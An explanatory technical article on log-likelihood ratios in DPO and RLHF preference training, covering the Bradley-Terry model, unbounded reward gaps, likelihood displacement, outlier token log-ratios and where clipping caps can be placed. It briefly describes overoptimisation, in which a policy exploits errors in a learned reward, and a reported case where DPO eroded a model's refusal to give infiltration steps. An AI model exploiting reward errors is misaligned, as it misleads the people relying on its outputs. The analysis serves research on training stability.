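# Clipping log-likelihood ratios in preference-based fine-tuning

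## What is the log-likelihood ratio, and why does preference training use it?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Developers often improve a model's responses through preference-based fine-tuning. They collect comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and then adjust the language model so that the picked responses gain probability relative to the others. Many of these methods score a response by a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the response's probability under the model in training minus the logarithm of its probability under a fixed reference model. This ratio has no upper or lower limit, so some methods clip it, or a quantity built from it, by replacing any value outside a chosen interval with the nearest end of the interval.

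The model in training goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the symbol π. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the same network as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which it learns to imitate good example responses. For a prompt x and a response y, the log-ratio is

ℓ(x,y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x).

The log-likelihood ratio is zero when the response is as probable as it was under the reference model, positive when it has become more probable, and negative when it has become less probable. Logarithms here are natural, so the ratio is measured in nats.

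The raw probability of a response is a poor score because even good responses have tiny probabilities under any model if they are long or unusually worded. Subtracting the response's log-probability before training from its current log-probability removes most of that effect and leaves the change since then. The ratio also has a more formal justification in the mathematics of learning from comparisons.

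### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference dataset is a collection of triplets (x, y_w, y_l), where x is a prompt, y_w is the chosen response and y_l is the rejected one. One dialogue dataset from the early experiments holds 170,000 conversations between a person and an automated assistant, each ending in two candidate replies and a label for the one a human preferred. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a strong language model now labels most of the popular datasets instead.

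Comparisons of this kind contain no scores. To get scores out of them one needs a statistical model of how people choose, and the usual one is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99%. Only the difference counts: adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing.

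The Bradley-Terry model makes a fairly strong assumption about people, that a given difference in reward produces the same degree of agreement on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, object that judgments are noisier on some prompts, such as those where the task is unclear, and they divide the reward difference by a scale that varies with the prompt. With a reward model as judge, one version of their method won 68% and 65% of its comparisons with the standard method on two sets of prompts. That version also uses the strength of each preference and corrects for response length, so we can infer little about the noise assumption alone from this result. Most work uses the plain Bradley-Terry model.

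### The KL-regularised objective

The older way to use preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, choosing the r under which the observed labels are most likely. Then they train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model:

maximise over π: E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the average E taken over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Written out, it is simply the average of ℓ(x,y) over the policy's own responses. So the log-ratio is already present in this objective, as a cost: a response with log-ratio ℓ has βℓ subtracted from its reward, and β sets the price.

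Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalizing the policy's divergence from the reference model. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, which came from a model close to the reference. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a single high-reward response.

If the policy may be any probability distribution at all, the objective has an exact solution. The derivation takes four steps.

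1. Put both terms under one average, so that the task is to maximise E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ].
2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum: minimise E[ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ].
3. Write r/β as log exp(r/β) and move it into the denominator, which becomes π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Over all responses this product does not sum to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Its sum is the normalising term Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Dividing the product by Z(x) makes it a distribution, at the cost of an extra −log Z(x) in the objective.
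4. What remains is the KL divergence between π and that new distribution, minus log Z(x). No choice of π affects Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The optimal policy for a reward r is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. The smaller β is, the more strongly reward affects the weights. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's weight by e^10, or about 22,000.

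### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

The formula does not help much as it stands, because nobody can compute Z(x). It is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text) there are 10^1000 responses of length 200 alone. The contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

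r(x,y) = β · log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The reward of a response is therefore β times its log-ratio under the optimal policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For any policy, β · ℓ(x,y) is called the implicit reward.

The troublesome term now drops out. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What survives is the reward gap

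Δ = β · ℓ(x,y_w) − β · ℓ(x,y_l).

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, Z is 0.9 + 0.1 · e² ≈ 1.64, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of about 0.55 and B about 0.45. The implicit rewards are then about −0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Each is below the true reward by β log Z, or about 0.25, so this term cancels when we subtract one from the other, and the difference is exactly 1.

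Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy to make the observed labels as likely as possible. Its loss, averaged over the dataset, is

L = −E[ log σ(Δ) ].

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-ratios is then also zero, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's.

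Rafailov and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-ratio does not in effect rule out any rewards, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. For any reward function, there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Two rewards that differ in this way produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

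Preference training uses the log-ratio because it lets one network serve as both reward model and policy, and turns a reinforcement learning problem into something close to ordinary classification, with no text to generate during training. Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. The two reference values never change, so developers can compute them before training. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

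The derivation doesn't require the preference pairs to come from the reference model, but the choice of reference model still matters. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that generated the responses in the dataset. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses.

Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a direct comparison, human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of cases. These margins are modest and come from one task, though the team had barely tuned β. DPO probably spread as much because it was simple as because of its win rates. In 2025 and 2026, developers of open models have run DPO at different stages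 of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) use it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For its reasoning models, *Ministral 3* (2026) uses it after reinforcement learning, on pairs freshly sampled from the policy.

### A sum over tokens, with no limit

A language model produces a response one token at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

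ℓ(x,y) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) ).

The original derivation treats a whole response as one choice, so it doesn't show whether the individual terms of this sum mean anything. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a separate choice and derives the same loss. The total reward is then β times the sum of the token log-ratios, plus a value that depends only on the prompt and, like Z(x), cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Under this interpretation, each token's log-ratio is its share of the credit for the response.

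Small changes in token probabilities can make a whole response far more probable while implying only a fairly mild preference for it. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.05 nats relative to the reference model, each token becomes about 5% more probable. The log-ratio of the response is 200 × 0.05 = 10, so the response is e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as probable as under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 experiments, its implicit reward is 1. If the probability of the rejected response hasn't changed, the reward gap is also 1, and the policy's implied probability that a person prefers the chosen response is 73%.

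The sum also depends on length. With 400 tokens and the same change in each, the log-ratio is 20 and the implicit reward is 2, even though the text is no better. Some developers therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this mean with β = 5, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same normalisation and β for an OLMo 2 model. A threshold chosen for one scale will not work on the other. For a response of 200 tokens, the log-ratio of 10 becomes an average of 0.05, and β = 5 on the mean is equivalent to β = 0.025 on the sum.

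The log-ratio ℓ has no lower bound, because the policy can give a response a probability arbitrarily close to zero, and the logarithm then goes to minus infinity. For a given response, ℓ cannot exceed −log π_ref(y|x), because no probability exceeds one. This upper bound is very high for ordinary text. If the reference model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of one half, the bound is about 139 nats. It rises without limit as the response becomes less probable under the reference model, so no single upper bound holds for all responses.

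By contrast, the optimal policy's log-ratio is bounded if the true reward always lies between 0 and some maximum R_max. In that case, Z(x) lies between 1 and exp(R_max/β), so by the formula for the optimal policy, the log-ratio lies between −R_max/β and R_max/β. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) states this range in terms of the probability ratio. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the range is −10 to 10, and the response in the example above is right at the upper end. The DPO loss does not enforce this range, so a policy in the middle of training can have log-ratios far outside it, which can lead to training failures.

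### The clip operator

Clipping imposes a range from outside. For a threshold R > 0, Huang and colleagues define the operator as

clip_R(z) = max{ min{R, z}, −R }.

Clipping leaves values between −R and R unchanged, lowers anything above R to R, and raises anything below −R to −R. With R = 5, the log-ratio of 10 from the example becomes 5, while a log-ratio of −3 stays the same. The argument z can be the log-ratio of one response or a quantity built from several log-ratios, such as the reward gap, which Huang and colleagues clip in χPO, their variant of DPO.

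Clipping is meant to stop a few responses with extreme ratios from dominating a loss or an average. The clipped quantity also has a known, finite range, even if the log-ratio itself does not. Proofs about learning from limited data often need such a range, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out.

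## What goes wrong when the ratio has no limit?

An unlimited log-ratio can cause three problems in preference training. The reward gap may have no finite optimum, the chosen response may lose probability while the loss falls, and a few extreme log-ratios may dominate an average or a gradient. These problems have different causes, and a training run can have one without the others.

### A reward gap with no finite optimum

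Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that a share p of the labels favours A. If Δ is the implicit reward of A minus that of B, the average DPO loss on this pair is

L(Δ) = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ).

The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, or Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). This gap is 1.39 when p = 0.8 and 4.6 when p = 0.99. When p = 1, the second term disappears. The remaining term, −log σ(Δ), is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

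*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* shows that β stops restraining the policy when the log-likelihood ratio has no limit (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024).

1. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, so that the true preference probability is 1.
2. The Bradley-Terry model then requires σ( r(A) − r(B) ) = 1. No finite difference in reward satisfies this, so the difference must go to infinity.
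3. By the formula for the optimal policy, π(B)/π(A) = π_ref(B)/π_ref(A) · exp( −(r(A) − r(B))/β ).
4. As the reward difference goes to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero for every positive β. The optimal policy never produces B, however large β is and however probable B was under the reference model.

When the preference for A over B is 80%, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 4 if β = 1 but by only 1.15 if β = 10, so a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty has less effect as the preference approaches certainty.

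Few real preferences are unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out that preference datasets typically have one label per pair, or at most a few. They prove that if no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own adjustable parameter, every global minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite gap on every training pair, for any β above zero. A larger β can slow the approach to this solution.

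Gheshlaghi Azar's team also tested DPO and their alternative loss, IPO, on a toy problem with three possible responses and one label for each pair, in which the first response beat both others. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on the first response at every regularisation strength they tried. IPO has a finite target for the gap, and its model stayed near the reference model when regularisation was strong.

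Unlike the models in these toy settings, a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. Developers also usually stop training after one to three passes through the data, so no run gets near an infinite gap. The proofs show which direction the loss pushes the gap, but not how far the gap will move in a given run.

In theory, the older pipeline with a separate reward model has the same infinite optimum. In practice, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe, developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and gives finite rewards, and β can then limit how far the policy moves from the reference model in the second stage. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

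### Chosen responses that lose probability

The reward gap depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of 10 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one give a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.13. Log-ratios of −10 and −30 give the same gap and loss, but the chosen response is now 22,000 times less probable than it was under the reference model. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training.

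In the idealised setting of Fisch and colleagues, a policy reaches the global minimum of the loss if the rejected responses' total probability goes to zero and each chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Such a policy may put nearly all of its probability on responses that nobody has labelled.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, map the loss for a single pair whose chosen and rejected responses have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 under the reference model. The loss is lowest where the rejected response's probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability. They also compare the derivatives of the loss, which are βσ(−Δ)/π(y_l|x) with respect to the rejected response's probability and −βσ(−Δ)/π(y_w|x) with respect to the chosen response's probability. At the start of training, taking a small amount of probability from the rejected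 response therefore lowers the loss four times as much as giving the same amount to the chosen one. The imbalance grows as the rejected response becomes less likely.

Cho and colleagues conclude that updates become unbounded as π(y_l|x) approaches zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to that probability does become unbounded, but training adjusts logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and the derivative with respect to a response's log-probability never exceeds β in size. Their point about where the minimum lies is more persuasive.

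If the data held a single pair and every response had its own independent logit, a small gradient step on the DPO loss would always make the chosen response more probable. When the chosen response becomes less probable, the cause must therefore be something the responses share or the combined effect of many pairs.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, study a simplified classifier in which training pushes one output down. Every other output's logit rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gains the most. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and training takes one step of size 1 against the third. The probabilities become about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second token's probability falls even though training didn't push against it directly.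 This is called the squeezing effect. In a language model, it can also lower the probability of the chosen response, because the chosen and rejected responses depend on the same parameters. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes to several earlier papers the finding that displacement is related to pairs whose two responses have similar representations in the model, which fits this effect.

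Some decline is to be expected even when training works properly. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues start from an identity for responses drawn from the reference model:

E[ β · ℓ(x,y) ] = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right-hand side is negative unless the two models are equal, so any change to the policy from the reference model lowers the average log-ratio of the reference model's own responses. If the reference model was fine-tuned on the chosen responses, they resemble its typical output, so their average log-ratio should fall too. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed, since even the exact optimal policy in the earlier example with responses A and B has an average log-ratio of about −0.29 under the reference model.

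Rafailov and colleagues tested the prediction by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them widened. Without it, the average implicit reward had no clear trend, and the reward of chosen responses stayed above zero. But the identity doesn't limit how far the rewards fall or determine which responses gain the lost probability.

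Where the probability goes matters more than the decline itself. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* recounts a case from Razin and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to list steps for infiltrating a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could end up complying. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of a standard preference dataset. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected one faster, and they infer that the lost probability moved to responses unlike those in the data. That is plausible, but two exact texts hold only a tiny part of a model's probability, and some of the loss could have gone to close paraphrases.

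### Extreme log-ratios as a source of noise

A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare, extreme values contribute a large part of its average. Log-ratios can be heavy-tailed because each is a sum over hundreds of tokens, and a single token can add a very large term.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) compares token probabilities before and after DPO in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Most tokens changed little on average, but a small share changed drastically, some with average log-ratios around −10. Lower values of β produced more of these extremes. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the probability of the token that ends a response fell the most, and models trained with a low β generally wrote longer answers. A change concentrated in one token can therefore alter the model's overall behaviour. The KL penalty applies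 to whole responses, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it does not effectively prevent extremes at single tokens.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After DPO, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest one in each response was typically around −10. A large part of the fall in a response's likelihood came from a few outlier tokens. Most of the text barely changed, which may be why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely.

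How much noise the extremes cause depends on what a method does with them.

- **Averages of log-ratios.** Suppose a developer estimates the KL divergence from 1,000 responses, of which 999 have a log-ratio of 1 and one has a log-ratio of 500. The estimate is about 1.5, and the single outlier supplies a third of it. A different sample without the outlier gives 1. For responses drawn from the policy, such extremes are almost always positive, because the chance of a log-ratio below −c is at most e^(−c). For responses drawn from the reference model, they are almost always negative.
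- **The DPO loss.** A pair with a gap of −50, perhaps a mislabelled one, has a loss of about 50. In a batch of 64 pairs, that is more than the other 63 contribute together if their gaps are zero. The gradient is much less affected, since this pair's weight is only twice that of a pair with no gap.
- **Gradients within a response.** The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability. For a token with a probability of 0.99 this is 0.01, and for a very improbable token it is almost 1. Im and colleagues suggest that such improbable tokens dominate the gradient and may cause the outliers.
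- **Exponentiated log-ratios.** Some methods use the probability ratio itself, e^ℓ. One response with a log-ratio of 10 then outweighs 999 responses with a log-ratio of zero by 22 to 1. Larger values can overflow, which means that they exceed the largest number the computer's format can hold. For ordinary 32-bit numbers this happens when ℓ passes about 88.7. A 200-token response gets there if each token's log-probability rises by 0.45 nats. The DPO loss avoids this overflow if the software computes log σ in a numerically stable way, but χPO, whose link function contains the ratio, needs some protection.

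### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy exploits errors in a learned reward and the true quality of its responses falls. The learned reward keeps rising while people's opinion of the responses gets worse. DPO's implicit reward comes from the same limited labels and can be wrong in the same way.

*From r to Q* includes a small test of this using beam search, which generates text by keeping several candidate continuations and looking for the most probable one overall. Rafailov and colleagues show that on a DPO-trained policy, this amounts to searching for high learned reward. Keeping five candidates instead of one raised the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the human-preferred ones, by 10 to 15%. Searching harder, with more than five candidates, made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate.

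The infinite gap probably contributes most. It allows the implicit reward from a single accidental label to keep growing for as long as training runs, and it removes the finite optimum that normally lets β restrain the policy. Huang and colleagues prove a related result, that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overoptimisation in offline training, which uses a fixed dataset. An overoptimised model fits inaccuracies in the reward and drifts away from good responses that the data cover.

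Falling likelihood contributes to overoptimisation when the lost probability goes to responses outside the data, where no label can correct the implicit reward. A moderate decline that follows from the KL identity is not overoptimisation. Heavy tails mainly cause noise and numerical instability, which can ruin a training run even if the learned reward is accurate.

### How far the sigmoid limits the damage

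There is a reasonable case that DPO already contains a brake. The gradient of its loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−Δ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

The factor σ(−Δ) is 0.5 when the gap Δ is 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore have almost no influence on further training. If the gap grew at a rate equal to this factor, going from 5 to 10 would take about 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5, so an optimum at infinity may hardly matter in a short training run.

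But how soon the sigmoid factor slows training depends on β. The factor drops below 1% at a gap of 4.6, which corresponds to a difference of 46 nats between the two log-ratios when β = 0.1, and 460 nats when β = 0.01, the best setting for the Mistral model in Liu's tests. A policy with a low β can therefore move very far from the reference model before the sigmoid slows it down. Even when the factor for one pair is small, updates from other pairs change the same parameters and can keep widening that pair's gap.

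The sigmoid also slows useful corrections. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers pairs for which the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the difference is 30 nats and β = 0.1. Once training has reduced the difference by 20 nats, the reward gap is 2 and the gradient factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. The loss is now low, but the policy is still e^10 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. The paper describes such policies as trapped. That is a little strong, since the gradient never reaches zero, but a training run of ordinary length may well end with the policy still in this state.

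Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. After DPO with β = 0.1, the Mistral model's implicit reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. With β = 0.005, the figures were 77% and 70%. Length may explain part of the gap between the two measures, because longer responses tend to have lower probability regardless of quality.

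### How common the failures are now

Recent papers often report falling likelihood. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero. Likelihood also falls in models that take images as input. In the experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen response's implicit reward rose at first under DPO, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

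Likelihood often declines while benchmark scores improve, so the number of papers that report a decline is a poor guide to how often training fails. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and scored each on two benchmarks. DPO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons. The one drop was small, from 5.40 to 5.30 on a ten-point scale.

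SimPO, a related method that drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability, did worse. Gemma3-4B's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 7.6 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.7 after SimPO. Afanasyev and Iov attribute the drop to the model unlearning good responses, but this explanation is uncertain because the same model's score on the other benchmark rose.

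Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and many of the papers propose a replacement for DPO, so the researchers had a reason to look for settings where DPO performs poorly. The studies establish that falling likelihood and extreme token log-ratios are common side effects of DPO. Collapse looks much rarer and seems to depend heavily on β and the model. At β = 0.005, only one of Liu's two 7-billion-parameter models degenerated.

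## Where can the cap be placed, and what does it do to the loss and its gradient?

A cap can go at several points between the log-ratio and the final training objective, and the table compares four of them. ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. R, c and τ are thresholds, α and γ are positive constants, and r is a reward between 0 and 1.

| Where the cap sits | Resulting term | Range of the term | Effect beyond the cap |
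|---|---|---|---|
| Each response's log-ratio | β·clip_R(ℓ_w) − β·clip_R(ℓ_l) | −2βR to 2βR | That response's gradient is zero |
| The reward gap | clip_c(Δ) | −c to c | The whole pair's gradient is zero |
| The exponential in a link function | exp(clip(α·ℓ)) + γ·ℓ | No limit, because γ·ℓ is outside the cap | The slope in ℓ drops to γ |
| The sampled log-ratio in a KL penalty | r − β·clip_τ(ℓ) | −βτ to 1 + βτ | The penalty stays at its limit |

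Gradient descent responds to the slope of the loss, so the last column matters at least as much as the range.

### A cap on the reward gap

Huang and colleagues cap the reward gap in χPO. The same cap in DPO gives the loss

L = −log σ( clip_c(Δ) ).

Take c = 2, which is the χPO threshold of 2R_max when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The loss then lies between −log σ(2) ≈ 0.127 and −log σ(−2) ≈ 2.127. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response lies between 0.119 and 0.881. The derivative is

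dL/dΔ = −σ(−Δ) if −2 < Δ < 2, and 0 if Δ < −2 or Δ > 2.

Inside the interval, the loss and its gradient are the same as in ordinary DPO. As the gap rises from −2 to 2, the pair's weight σ(−Δ) falls smoothly from 0.881 to 0.119, then drops abruptly to zero at 2. Every pair starts with a gap of zero, so a symmetric cap excludes no pairs at the start. With β = 0.1, the difference between the two log-ratios has to change by 20 nats before a cap of 2 affects the pair.

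At the upper end, the cap stops a correctly ranked pair from widening its own gap any further. How much this changes depends on the length of the run. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) solves the growth of a single gap under continuous gradient descent. For a gap that starts at zero, the solution is

e^Δ + Δ = β²t + 1,

where t is training time. The gap grows without limit, but only logarithmically. It reaches 2 when β²t is 8.4. A run that ends at β²t = 100 would finish with a gap of 4.6 without the cap and 2 with it.

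A cap in units of reward can fail to limit the runs that move furthest from the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) uses a simple model in which a pair effectively stops training once its gradient falls to a fixed tolerance. In this model, the final difference in log-ratios is largest at an intermediate β, where the reward gap is only about 1.28, so a cap of 2 would never take effect there. In experiments with plain stochastic gradient descent, the KL divergence per token was highest at β = 0.002, at 0.83, compared with 0.04 to 0.54 at three other settings. At β = 0.002, a cap of 2 on the reward gap would hardly restrict training, because it allows the log-ratios to differ by up to 1,000 nats.

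### Pairs below the lower end

Since every gap starts at zero, a pair falls below −2 only if updates from other pairs push it there. At β = 0.1, this means the rejected response has gained more than 20 nats of log-likelihood relative to the chosen one. Ordinary DPO gives such a pair a weight close to the maximum of 1. The capped loss gives it a weight of zero, even though this is where correction is most needed. The pair then recovers only if updates from other pairs move it back into the interval.

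Machine learning researchers knew of this trade-off before preference training existed. *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (2017) discusses it for the hinge loss, which is zero above a chosen margin and rises in a straight line below it. Capping the rising part makes the loss less sensitive to outliers, but a network unit whose input leaves the interval where the loss still slopes has a zero derivative and can no longer be trained. A smooth curve with some slope outside that interval worked better in the paper's experiments.

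A lower cap removes the gradient from badly misranked pairs. This helps when a pair is mislabelled, as some are, but only a little, because the sigmoid already limits the pair's weight. The cap also prevents any correction of correctly labelled pairs that fall below it, so for gradient-based training it seems to do more harm than good. The stronger reason for a lower cap is that some proofs need the loss to have a finite maximum.

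The DPO loss is convex in the gap, so its slope always leads towards the optimum. With the lower cap, the loss is flat below −2 and no longer convex. If 80% of labels favour response A over response B, the average capped loss still has its minimum at a gap of 1.39, but gradient descent on this pair alone would never get there from a gap of −3.

### A cap on each response's log-ratio

When the cap applies to each log-ratio separately, one response can drop out of the gradient while the other stays in. Write Δ_R for the gap computed from the capped log-ratios, and 1{…} for a factor that is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient for one pair is

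Clipping the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, ℓ_w and ℓ_l, to [−R, R] before subtracting them gives the DPO loss the gradient −β · σ(−Δ_R) · [ 1{−R < ℓ_w < R} · ∇ log π(y_w|x) − 1{−R < ℓ_l < R} · ∇ log π(y_l|x) ], where Δ_R is β times the difference between the clipped log-ratios. If a response's log-ratio is outside the range, its term in the brackets is zero.

Clipping each response's log-ratio separately can help by removing DPO's incentive to suppress rejected responses without limit. With R = 10, the loss stops pushing the rejected response down once its log-ratio falls below −10, but still pushes the chosen response up.

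The same rule does harm when the chosen response has lost probability. Suppose β = 0.1, ℓ_w = −12 and ℓ_l = −8. The cap replaces ℓ_w with −10, so the capped gap is −0.2 and the pair's weight is 0.55, but the chosen response's gradient term is zero. The remaining gradient only lowers the probability of the rejected response. During likelihood displacement, the cap therefore removes the one part of this pair's gradient that would raise the chosen response's probability again.

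If each log-ratio is capped at −10, values of −12 and −30 both become −10. The pair then counts as a tie, with a loss of 0.69 and no gradient, although its true scaled gap is 1.8 in the right direction. A cap of 2 on the gap would not affect this pair, because a fall shared by both responses cancels before the cap applies. Huang and colleagues call capping single implicit rewards "misguided" because each prompt's normalising term no longer cancels and the cap can exclude the right policy.

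The one technical advantage of separate caps is that they limit the gradient with respect to a response's probability. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that this gradient is unbounded in DPO when each probability is its own parameter. With separate caps, the gradient is zero once the probability falls below e^(−R) times its reference value. Capping the gap does not limit the gradient, because both probabilities can shrink together while the gap stays at zero. The advantage is small for language models, because training adjusts logits rather than the probabilities directly.

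### A cap inside the exponential

The link function of χPO adds the probability ratio to its logarithm, so the implicit reward of a response with log-ratio ℓ is β(e^ℓ + ℓ). Because of the exponential, a cap on the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses takes effect after a fairly small rise in the chosen response's log-ratio, but only after a very large fall in the rejected one's. With β = 0.05 and both log-ratios starting at zero, the gap reaches a cap of 2 if the chosen log-ratio alone rises to 3.6 or the rejected one alone falls to −39. In DPO with the same β, either change would have to be 40 nats.

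For their experiments, Huang and colleagues used a more general link function with a cap inside it. In terms of the log-ratio, it is

exp( clip_[−88, 20](α·ℓ) ) + γ·ℓ.

This cap keeps the log-ratio between −88 and 20 for numerical stability. The paper reports that the exponential tended to underflow (round to zero) for very negative log-ratios, and that an upper limit of 20 reduced instability. With the cap, the exponential ranges from about 6 × 10^(−39) to 4.9 × 10^8. The second term, γ·ℓ, is outside the cap, so the implicit reward still has no limit in either direction.

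The slope of this function with respect to ℓ is α·exp(αℓ) + γ inside the interval and γ outside it. A response beyond the cap therefore keeps a DPO-style gradient, with βγ in place of β, which avoids the zero-gradient regions of the first two placements. With α = 1, though, the slope just below the upper limit of 20 is still about 485 million, so the cap does little to prevent large gradients from responses with log-ratios that are high but below the limit.

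Huang and colleagues justify the upper limit with their result that the optimal policy's probability ratio is at most about 1 + R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 21, or 3.0 as a log-ratio. A log-ratio cap of 20 is consistent with the bound but far too loose to enforce it. Their published training settings include the range from −88 to 20 but no threshold for the reward gap, so the cap in the experiments limits a different quantity from the cap in the theorem.

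### A cap in the KL penalty

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* analyses the KL-regularised objective with a cap on the log-ratio. The policy then maximises the average of

r(x,y) − β · clip_τ( ℓ(x,y) ).

With β = 0.1 and τ = 10, each sampled response contributes a number between −1 and 2. The width of this range, 1 + 2βτ, limits how noisy an average over samples can be, but the cap also introduces error.

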